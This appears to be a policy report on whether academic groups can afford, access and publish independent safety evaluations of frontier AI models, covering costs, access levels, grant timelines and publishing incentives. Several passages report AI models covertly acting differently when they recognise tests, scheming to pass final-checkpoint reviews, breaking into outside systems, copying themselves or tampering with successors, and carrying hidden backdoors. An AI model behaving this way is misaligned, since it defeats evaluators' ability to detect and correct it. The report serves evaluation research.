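| Settings | 3 | 3 | Assumption: two scaffolds at high effort, and one of them again at lower effort |
| Runs | 1,065 | 1,065 | 71 × 5 × 3 |
| Average cost per run | $2 | $10 | Small limit: assumption. Large limit: AISI's average in March 2026, assumed to apply to all 71 tasks and all settings |
| Cost of runs | $2,130 | $10,650 | Runs × cost per run |
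| Trial runs and reruns | $1,065 | $5,325 | Assumption: half as much again |
| **Total** | **$3,195** | **$15,975** | |
| Share of the grant's computing line | 32% | 160% | Assumption: $10,000 a year |

The $2 estimate is based on AISI's most expensive runs, which cost just under $60 for up to 50 million tokens. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $3, but the estimate is lower because easy tasks end early. The $10,000 is the least certain figure in the table because grants vary too much for there to be a standard amount. The nearest evidence is the 2024 survey, in which most academics had nothing to spend on cloud computing, so they would have needed new money even for the smaller test.

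On these assumptions, the group could test three models a year at the small limit but none at the large limit. The $10 average comes from models available by late 2025. If a newer model costs three times as much to run, which is the low end of the yearly rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, the totals become about $9,600 and $48,000. Ten repeats, AISI's normal number, would double those totals. Longer tasks cost more. The same plan would cost about $73,000 with the 36 research tasks that Li and colleagues used, at the $89.90 per attempt they paid for Claude Opus 4.7.

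Even so, $16,000 is not a large sum for a serious safety review. METR's deep assessment of Anthropic took more than half a year of one person's time, which would cost most universities considerably more. But universities are used to paying for people and equipment, and few grants set aside cash for thousands of API calls. Hugging Face argues that academic groups now run out of money before they run out of technical skill. That seems right for tests with large token limits, but it is not true of a $50 test or a $2,600 study of behaviour.

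### How far cheaper methods can help

Groups can save money without changing the test. Providers commonly charge half price for requests that can wait, as *EvalDetectBench* notes. *FutureSim* (2026) used coding subscriptions at about $220 a month for its long forecasting runs, because the same work through an API might have cost ten times as much. Groups can also publish their full logs so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. Free credits from developers would cover part of the bill, if a group can get them.

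Running fewer tasks saves more computing. Hugging Face cites reductions of 100 to 200 times for simple question-and-answer tests, with almost the same ranking of models. Agent tests have far fewer questions, and each takes many steps, so the best methods reduce computing by a factor of only two to three and a half. No general method exists for reducing the computing needed by tests in which every attempt involves training a model.

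Ndzomga's rule, which keeps only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, is the most practical method for agents. If it cut the 71 hacking tasks by 44 to 70%, as it did for other tests, the large-limit budget would fall from about $16,000 to between $4,800 and $8,900, within the assumed grant. The rule requires results from many earlier agents, and it fails when a test has few tasks of medium difficulty, as on one scientific programming benchmark where only four tasks qualified. Ndzomga recommends the short version for routine rankings and the full one for large gains in ability.

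A safety reviewer is often looking for such a jump, and the rule removes the tasks that would reveal it. In the mathematics results from Arnal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 66 problems that none of the other eight models could solve. A reviewer who had chosen tasks by those eight models' success rates would have dropped all 66, because the rate on each was zero. The short test might still have ranked Astra first, but it would not have shown how far ahead it was.

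Stopping runs early when they seem likely to fail has a similar weakness, although it could save money. Failed runs accounted for 62% of the cost of the mathematics study. *EarlyEval* describes software that predicts the outcome during a run and stops the run once the prediction is certain enough. But a hacking task that a model solves after 40 million tokens looks like a failure for most of the run. If the software was trained on runs by weaker models, it might stop a stronger model shortly before it succeeded.

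AISI is trying to predict the results of large runs from small ones, but doesn't yet know how well this can work. In the meantime, a small group can check whether its token limit was too low. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. Because the score is still rising, the group should report 43% as a minimum. The group still won't know how high the score would go with more tokens, and a regulator may need to know that to judge whether the model has passed a danger level.

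Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. If a model does something dangerous in a share *q* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the 1,065 runs in the budget give a 66% chance. Cutting the tasks by 44% lowers that chance to 45%, and cutting them by 70% lowers it to 27%. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost $30,000 at $10 each. Choosing tasks carefully helps only if the reviewer already knows where the behaviour is likely to appear. Short tasks are a better option where they can bring the behaviour out, because 3,000 runs at the highest price per attempt in *CFAgentBench* would cost less than $900.

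## What can be tested without the weights or access before release?

Access limits which tests a research group can run, even if the group has plenty of money for tokens. Anyone with an account can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record the answer. To find out whether the model could have helped more than it did, a group often needs access that only the developer can give.

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and read outputs, which sometimes include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access may also let the reviewer see log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was, or fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets the reviewer read and change the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and compute gradients, which show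 how small changes inside the model would alter its output. The reviewer doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this, because a developer can keep them on its own servers and offer even white-box tools through an API, as Charnock and colleagues explain.

### Three levels of access

Reviewers need information and time as well as access to the model, so Charnock and colleagues combine all three in their access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

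| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box API, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the reviewer defines, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards and their performance, the company's assertions about its own tests | Settings and tool configurations, a detailed description of the company's test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access |
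| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 includes far more access than customers get, and some professional reviews fall short of it. METR, for example, had only half the Level 1 minimum time with Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues used public information available in January 2026, so companies may privately give some reviewers more access.

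At Level 1, a reviewer can test how a model responds to direct requests, including whether it can plan an attack on a network and whether its filters stop a well-known trick. The version without refusal training is especially useful because a model can score low either by refusing or by lacking the knowledge. The chain of thought may also show that a model withheld an answer it could have given.

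A clean result at this level covers only the inputs the group tried. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, thousands of ordinary questions may reveal nothing. The reviewer must also take the company's word for some things. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such an assurance does not let an outsider check those results.

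Level 2 allows better measurement of rare behaviours. A black-box reviewer may need thousands of runs to see such a behaviour once. If the behaviour is a one-token answer, log-probabilities give its frequency in a single query. For example, a log-probability of −6.9 means a probability of *e*^−6.9, or about 0.001. This method is much less useful for agents, which can reach the same harmful act through a huge number of token sequences.

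Fine-tuning shows how much a model could do once someone has trained its refusals away. If the fine-tuned model still fails a dangerous task, reviewers have better evidence that it lacks the ability. But they may have chosen poor training examples, and a model could still behave well only because it has recognised the test.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a serious problem for reviewers. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't let a reviewer edit a model's reasoning in this way.

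Reading the chain of thought also isn't enough to tell whether a model recognizes a test. Using probes, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model recognized a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, and said so at a rate of 0.8%. With Level 3 access, an outside reviewer could repeat this measurement, suppress the internal signal and see whether the model then behaves worse.

Even Level 3 access can give false reassurance. A probe can miss kinds of deception absent from its training data, as Goyal and colleagues found with lies. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models and developers' own work. Examining a model's internals also can't show how carefully the company uses it.

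One kind of access can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities, for instance, save time because the reviewer needs fewer samples. But a full description of the training data would not make a backdoor easy to find through a black-box API. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now, and OpenAI has given outsiders log-probabilities and fine-tuning before. This is encouraging for universities, because they could use nearly everything in the first two levels remotely through an API.

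### Why testing after release falls short

A group without special access has to wait for the public product, which may come late or never. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, reports that in late June the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. Its author guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind internal ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, so a gap like this can narrow again, but outsiders can't count on that. When progress is faster, the same lag also means a larger difference in capability between public and internal models.

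Once a model is public, its safeguards affect test results. For example, a low hacking score for Claude Fable 5.1 may be a poor measure of what Mythos 5.1 can do, though the two models differ only in their safeguards. In the comments under the forum post, a METR employee wrote that being permanently subject to Claude Fable's safeguards would seriously harm METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. Another commenter reported that Apollo had no access to Fable without its strict filters on such research, although OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Researchers whose work had nothing to do with hacking also complained of refusals. These are informal remarks by people who want more access, but they describe a real measurement problem. A test of the public product shows what an ordinary user can do with it today, but not what an employee, a thief with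 the weights or a skilled attacker could do.

Rate limits are another obstacle, even for professional testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single API endpoint with a usage cap, which they quickly reach. The large hacking test budgeted earlier has 1,065 runs. If the average run uses about a sixth of its 50 million tokens, as AISI's costs suggest, the whole test needs about 9 billion. If the endpoint handled a million tokens a minute, one group could finish in about six days of non-stop running, but six groups sharing it equally would each need 37 days, even with larger grants.

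Customers often can't fine-tune the newest models. The forum post's author doesn't expect this to limit outsiders much, because developers already train their models well for most work. One commenter agreed for people who use a model to do research, but replied that fine-tuning and access to internals are much more important for studying the model itself. The commenter's point applies to reviewers, since they study the model itself.

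Repeating another group's test can also be difficult, because the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model since. A different score may then reflect a different model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have stable access to the same version even after newer ones replace it. This would help academic reviewers a great deal, since they often publish months after a test and rely on other groups to check the result.

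### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint, the version a company is about to release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks. OpenAI's models broke into HuggingFace during an internal safety test much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident.

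Companies also use new models internally before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the companies that build the most advanced future systems to use them internally first. Apollo worries that a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself there, or tamper with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, so testing the model alone cannot settle the question.

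Apollo's other argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can pass a test of the final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people cannot follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions, so testing it could reveal the scheming. The developer can also hide the problem by accident. If its staff see alarming reasoning during training and respond by training the model on examples with more pleasant reasoning, after enough rounds the model may have learned only to write pleasant reasoning.

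Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside experiments. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. The HuggingFace breach is stronger evidence for early access because it was a real incident. Testing the finished model would still have had some value. In OpenAI's later decoy experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems outside its task in more than half of runs. An outside group could perhaps have discovered that tendency too, but only after the break-in.

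How much working off site limits a group depends on the claim it wants to check. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also from Apollo, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors. The table compares what reviewers could check from a university with what they would need from inside the company.

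| Developer's claim | What a group could check from outside | What it would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Behaviour at several checkpoints, if the developer provides them | Training data, reward signals and a record of changes during training |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards subversion | The group's own tests through an API | Tools for suppressing the model's recognition of tests |
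| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Only what the company publishes | Logs of internal use |
| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | Whether the reasoning is readable, if the API shows it | Which internal work the monitors cover, and what they miss |

Testing checkpoints is the best opportunity for universities. Apollo suggests that an outside group could send a fixed set of tests to the developer, which would run them on its checkpoints and return the transcripts. The reviewers wouldn't see the training data or visit the office. They also couldn't follow up a strange result with new questions, which is why Apollo prefers giving evaluators access to checkpoints through an API. Either way, the testing could run alongside training without delaying the release.

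If a group sends its test to a developer, the developer can prepare a model for the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including private test questions. A group could hold back some questions until the model is released, then compare its scores on the two sets. If the model did much better on the questions the developer had seen, the group would have reason to distrust the earlier result.

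Apollo also suggests developing methods on old training runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value. This would suit academics particularly well, because a doctoral student could spend a year on an old run without a release deadline. The work would produce a better method for the next review, but it would not assess the current model.

Developers have begun to give a few outsiders earlier access to their models. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. Six Apollo staff will work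 within OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may see (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. It still gives much deeper access than any API, but few university groups could spare six people for four months.

### Access that others can withdraw

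Companies provide most access before release voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes short testing windows and limited API access to this dependence. Some evaluators are reluctant to say what access they have. One commenter on the forum post thought METR had good reason to keep any special access quiet, so that other organisations wouldn't pester developers for the same. Others objected strongly. Such secrecy would hurt universities in particular, because a group can't easily ask for access it doesn't know is available.

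Governments depend on goodwill too, as Britain found after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An American official justified the request by pointing out that the companies were American, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). The White House also wanted to make sure first that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

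The White House soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for this, confirmed it the next day. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had not shared its Mythos model with AISI.

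The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but it coincided with the launch of three new models. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it had a minister to argue its case. A university would have much less influence. A developer's consent may also not be enough, since a government can ask the developer to withhold a model. Groups outside the United States should probably not plan a project that depends entirely on early access to an American model.

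*Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. A university can download one, keep the same version for years, fine-tune it and inspect its activations without asking permission. It can also check how well evaluation methods work. For example, researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in the model and have a second team look for it with different levels of access. If black-box questions miss the behaviour and a probe finds it, they have learned something about both methods. Nobody outside the developer could run this experiment on a closed model.

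Of the findings from research on open-weight models, methods transfer best to closed ones. A way of measuring whether a model recognises a test may work on many models, even if the probe must be retrained for each one. Some attacks also transfer, as Zou and Kolter's did in 2023. Broad patterns of behaviour can appear in both kinds of model too. Apollo found that the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was capable of deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, as were closed models of the same period such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By studying Llama, a university could have discovered that this kind of deception was possible, but not how often o1 did it.

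Figures of that kind depend on a model's training, so they don't transfer to other models. Even a perfect study of one model's internals would not test the safety claims about another. Evidence about a company's filters doesn't transfer either, since filters sit outside the model and may be secret. Researchers also can't learn from an open-weight model whether another developer monitors its internal agents or what its staff did when a training run went wrong.

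The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, and further behind anything that a developer has not yet released. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a model less than a year behind is still at the frontier, so open-weight models are much better substitutes than the lag might suggest. But reviewers often want to study an ability that has only just appeared, and a model a few months behind may be too weak to show it.

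Equipment also limits what academic groups can test. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fits on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips but not on one with four. Many groups will therefore study models that are smaller, as well as older, than the frontier models under review.

Open-weight models also deserve review for their own sake. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so tests that include fine-tuning show what users could do with it. University groups can do this work to a high standard without special access, but only after the weights are released.

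### Is wider access safe?

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders more access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and some forms of white-box access might let an attacker reconstruct part of the weights. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

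A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has proposed a way to manage such risks. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. They describe seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
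- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They answer the security objection by arguing that different kinds of access carry different risks. They rate each type of access against each risk, then match it with technical, procedural or contractual protections. A reviewer who needs only a model's answers shouldn't receive its weights, and every permission should expire. Developers are responsible for some protections and evaluators for others. Google supported the project. The severity ratings rest on expert judgement, so developers and reviewers may still disagree about a particular case. But the approach is sensible because a company could no longer reject all outside access by citing the risks of the deepest access.

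Universities would have to take some of these risks especially seriously because students and visitors come and go, many people may share a computer, and a former member could keep a working password. A group could reduce the danger with named accounts that expire, a separate machine and a log of every query. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical protections for remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access. One suggestion is for developers to appoint a single person to deal with each group of reviewers.

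Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of lines of reasoning, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. A reviewer can remember a training method, so the usual protection for it is a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement may be a serious constraint for a doctoral student who needs to publish and might later want a job at a rival company.

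## Can university grants and projects keep pace with model releases?

Outside testers usually get an unreleased model for a few days to three weeks. A university group that first has to win a grant may wait more than a year for the money and people to test anything. Groups can avoid this wait in several ways, each of which helps with different kinds of review.

### The steps of a funded project

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of computer science at American universities, gives applicants at least 90 days between announcing a funding opportunity and the deadline, according to its guide to the process. A programme officer then usually sends the proposal to at least three outside experts. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives an average of 6.49 months from submission to decision in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, up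 from 5.87 months a year earlier. NSF decided 55% of proposals within 182 days, down from 66%. Issuing the award generally takes up to another 30 days. The agency's target for 2026 and 2027 is an average of six months from submission to decision, but meeting it would shorten the average wait by only about two weeks.

The group may then have to hire someone who can test AI agents. As a rough guide, NSF took an average of 123 days to fill one of its own posts in fiscal 2025. A university is unlikely to be much quicker unless it already has a suitable student.

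The research itself can last for years. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, the call for its core computing programme, allows up to $1 million over four years, and typical projects run for three to four years at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. A single paper takes much less time, a median of about five months in the survey by Hao and colleagues. Peer review then took about four months at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which closed submissions on 15 May 2025, announced decisions on 18 September and met in December.

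European funding isn't clearly faster. Under the rules of Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, applicants should hear the result within five months of the deadline and sign a grant agreement within eight. The European Research Council, which funds individual academics through the same programme, may take longer. The comparison is loose because these are limits and NSF's figures are averages. Still, applicants in either Europe or the United States should expect to wait more than half a year for money.

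### Fewer grants to win

American academics have also become less likely to get a grant. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. AAU, an association of leading research universities, cites a count of about 8,650 awards that year, the fewest since 1985.

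Fiscal 2026 was worse, with NSF on course for about 6,100 new grants, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024, according to 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of a report in Nature. Congress had cut the agency's budget by only 3%, as Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) reports, so most of the fall has other causes. NSF moved $1 billion into a central account that its core programmes could not use. It also began paying most new grants in full at the start instead of year by year, so the same budget starts fewer projects.

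These figures cover every field, and AI has probably been affected less than most. The White House's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NSF's budget by 57% while raising the agency's AI spending by about 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Much of the money in the central account is for a programme on major research challenges, whose subjects include AI. A proposal to test frontier models may therefore have a better than 19% chance of being funded. But it would compete with proposals to build AI or apply it to science, which fit the government's priorities at least as well.

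NSF's guide gives more encouraging odds. It says researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive, which would be a success rate of 43%. The figure probably leaves out people who never win an award, and it may be out of date.

### How long testers get before a release

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators had made public by April 2026. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the list quotes developers' system cards and METR's reports for each model. The table gives the list's entries for 2025 and 2026 and adds the two September releases.

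| Model | Outside tester | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR respectively |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | 7 days at most | Anthropic |
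| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days | METR, in Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI |

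GPT-5 had the longest window on the list. METR received access four weeks before release and spent three of them testing. Many developers never disclose how long testers had, so the list may not be typical. A long window can also be shorter in practice if the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through.

Even professional evaluators sometimes find these windows too short. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not test whether the final version worked. Evaluators can also get no pre-release access at all. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but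 Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

NSF takes about 28 weeks on average to decide on a proposal, more than nine times the length of a three-week test. No plausible reform of peer-reviewed grants would close that gap, so a group needs to have funding before it hears about the particular unreleased model it will test.

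### A grant proposed in September 2025

Suppose a group applied to NSF's core computing programme on 11 September 2025, one of the target dates listed in Arizona State University's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*. Three weeks later the federal government shut down for 43 days. NSF cancelled review panels, built up a backlog and restarted the panels on 8 December, according to a memo to its staff (NSF, 2025).

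The timeline below adds the 43 days to the average decision time for fiscal 2025, then allows 30 days for the award and 123 for hiring. It assumes five months of work and a conference with the same calendar as NeurIPS 2025. The last column shows Anthropic's main releases through September 2026, excluding the Haiku models and the later Sonnet models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for those two models, lists three of the spring releases as the models' predecessors.

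| Period | The project | Anthropic's releases |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | The group applies on 11 September; the shutdown delays the review | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 |
| January to March 2026 | Experts review the proposal | Opus 4.6 |
| April to June 2026 | NSF decides in early May and issues the award in early June | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July to September 2026 | The group looks for a researcher | Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
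| October 2026 to March 2027 | The researcher starts on about 8 October and finishes a first study | Not counted |
| May to September 2027 | The conference reviews the paper and accepts it | Not counted |

If each Fable and Mythos pair counts as one release, Anthropic made ten releases before the researcher's first day, or about one every six weeks. Without the shutdown, the researcher would have started in late August, after eight of them. The paper would appear two years after the proposal.

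Only the time between the test and publication, about eleven months in this case, makes the results out of date. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would make eight more releases in that time. The wait for the grant doesn't date the results, because the researcher could still test Opus 5.5 in October 2026 even though the proposal might have named Claude Opus 4.1 as an example. But the group cannot study any of the ten models that come out during that wait.

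The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the first proposal succeeds. A group that received a rejection in May 2026 would have had to revise its proposal substantially and wait for the next target date in September, a year after the first.

### Using money already in hand

A laboratory with a running grant, a gift or an endowed centre can start testing on the day a model comes out without applying for new funding, which saves about fourteen months of funding calls, decisions and hiring. Most tests of released products are cheap enough to fund this way. The large hacking test discussed earlier cost about $16,000, less than a tenth of what a typical NSF computing grant provides in a year.

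A long grant can help a group keep pace with model releases. NSF has to approve a change in a project's scope, but a group can propose a method and leave open which models it will test. If it wins four years of funding, it then has a budget for testing every release in that period. NSF's move towards fewer and longer awards shuts out more groups, but it lets the ones that succeed plan for ongoing review work.

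Spare money is very unevenly spread, however. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments that award doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly grew. If reviewing depends on funds already in hand, a few rich departments will do most of it, and groups with unusual expertise at poorer universities may be left out.

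Standing funds are enough for a research group to test a model after release, attack the safeguards of public products and critique a published risk report. Testing before release also requires someone in the group who is free that week and access from the developer, in addition to standing funds.

### Publishing sooner and building tests that last

A group can post its paper as a preprint as soon as the paper is finished. In the example, the results would come out in March 2027 instead of September, saving six of the 24 months. Preprints are most useful for tests of released models and for studies of open-weight models' internals, where readers can use the findings at once and repeat the experiments. They make little difference to a review before release, because the developer needs the results before launch and decides what the group may publish.

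Academics can also develop tests instead of reviewing individual models. A good test applies to models that didn't exist when the group wrote its proposal. Developers can also run it on their unreleased models, so the group contributes to testing before release without taking part directly. This approach has worked well for Berkeley's hacking tests.

CyberGym was useful to Anthropic for up to fifteen months and CVE-Bench to OpenAI for up to eighteen. Both tests outlasted many models but would have stopped being useful before a four-year grant ended. ExploitBench came out in May 2026, and on 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 100% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games.

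The four-month estimate for ExploitBench is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's score may be inflated. But a group that waited nine months for a grant to build such a test could easily find that models could by then solve most of the planned tasks.

A long grant would be better used to develop a method for producing new tasks. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with newer flaws, and a university could do the same every few months without changing the software that isolates the model and checks its answers. This work suits a three-year project and a doctoral student, and it reduces the risk that models have seen the answers. It doesn't help anyone judge a particular company's safeguards or check its risk report.

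### Fast grants

NSF staff review some proposals without outside experts, including those for RAPID and EAGER grants. RAPID grants pay up to $300,000 for one year of urgent research, and EAGER grants pay up to $400,000 over two years for untested ideas, according to Kent State University's *NSF Most Recent Changes*. Granted AI (2026), a grant-writing company, unofficially estimates that RAPID decisions usually take four to eight weeks. EAGER decisions should also be quicker than ordinary ones, since they too skip outside review.

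Either grant would pay for many large tests and a researcher's salary, but the timing is awkward. A group that applied for a RAPID grant on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, could have expected a decision between 5 March and 2 April and the award up to a month later. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April. The group could still have done a useful study of Opus 4.6 or a newer public model, but it would have missed every testing window in the meantime.

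NSF reserves RAPID grants for urgent research that can't wait because the data, facilities or equipment may soon be unavailable. A new model may not count as urgent. A group could argue that the developer will change or withdraw the model within months, but a programme officer would have to agree.

More fast funding may be coming. In August 2026, NSF announced 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion, with a mix of long awards and rapid short-term grants to test promising ideas. The agency will experiment with the speed of funding as well as the length of awards, according to *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* (Jamison, 2026). The US Department of Energy opened a $293 million programme on AI for science in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, but Allen and Taufer warn that such deadlines may favour universities with established teams and enough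 administrative staff to respond.

Fast grants best suit follow-up work after a release, such as repeating a developer's test or investigating an incident, and the first version of a new test. They could also support a long assessment inside a company, since METR's took eleven weeks and the developer would have to agree to it well in advance. Even a grant that takes only four weeks to arrive is too slow for a testing window of one to three weeks.

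Private donors have shown that much faster decisions are possible. In 2020 Fast Grants, a programme for Covid research, offered between $10,000 and $500,000 and promised an answer within 48 hours. A similar fund for AI reviews could pay a research group to test a model while it was still available to outside testers, if the group's members could drop their other work.

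## Does academic publishing reward review work, and can reviewers publish what they find?

A group with money and a free researcher still has to decide whether a review is worth that person's time. Academics advance mainly through publications, and a review may not lead to one, because referees may find the result too routine or the developer may not let the group publish it.

### What earns credit

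Most machine-learning researchers publish at large annual conferences, where referees look for novelty and likely influence as well as sound work. New methods do well by that standard. So do new datasets and benchmarks, because researchers who use them cite them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites studies which found that universities and funders still rely heavily on counts of papers and citations, although some institutions have tried to reward other kinds of output.

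Houssard's own study compares papers and code from about 9,250 AI projects. Academics tend to treat code as a means of getting a paper published, and studies in many fields have found that the code they share is often badly maintained or doesn't run. This is a problem for review work because its software needs ongoing repair, as the updates to CVE-Bench and ExploitGym showed. Whoever makes these repairs improves every later review but may not get a new paper from them.

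Teams that mixed academics and company researchers had more success with both papers and code, though this may only reflect the companies' greater resources. It still gives ambitious academics a reason to look for co-authors at the companies whose models need independent review.

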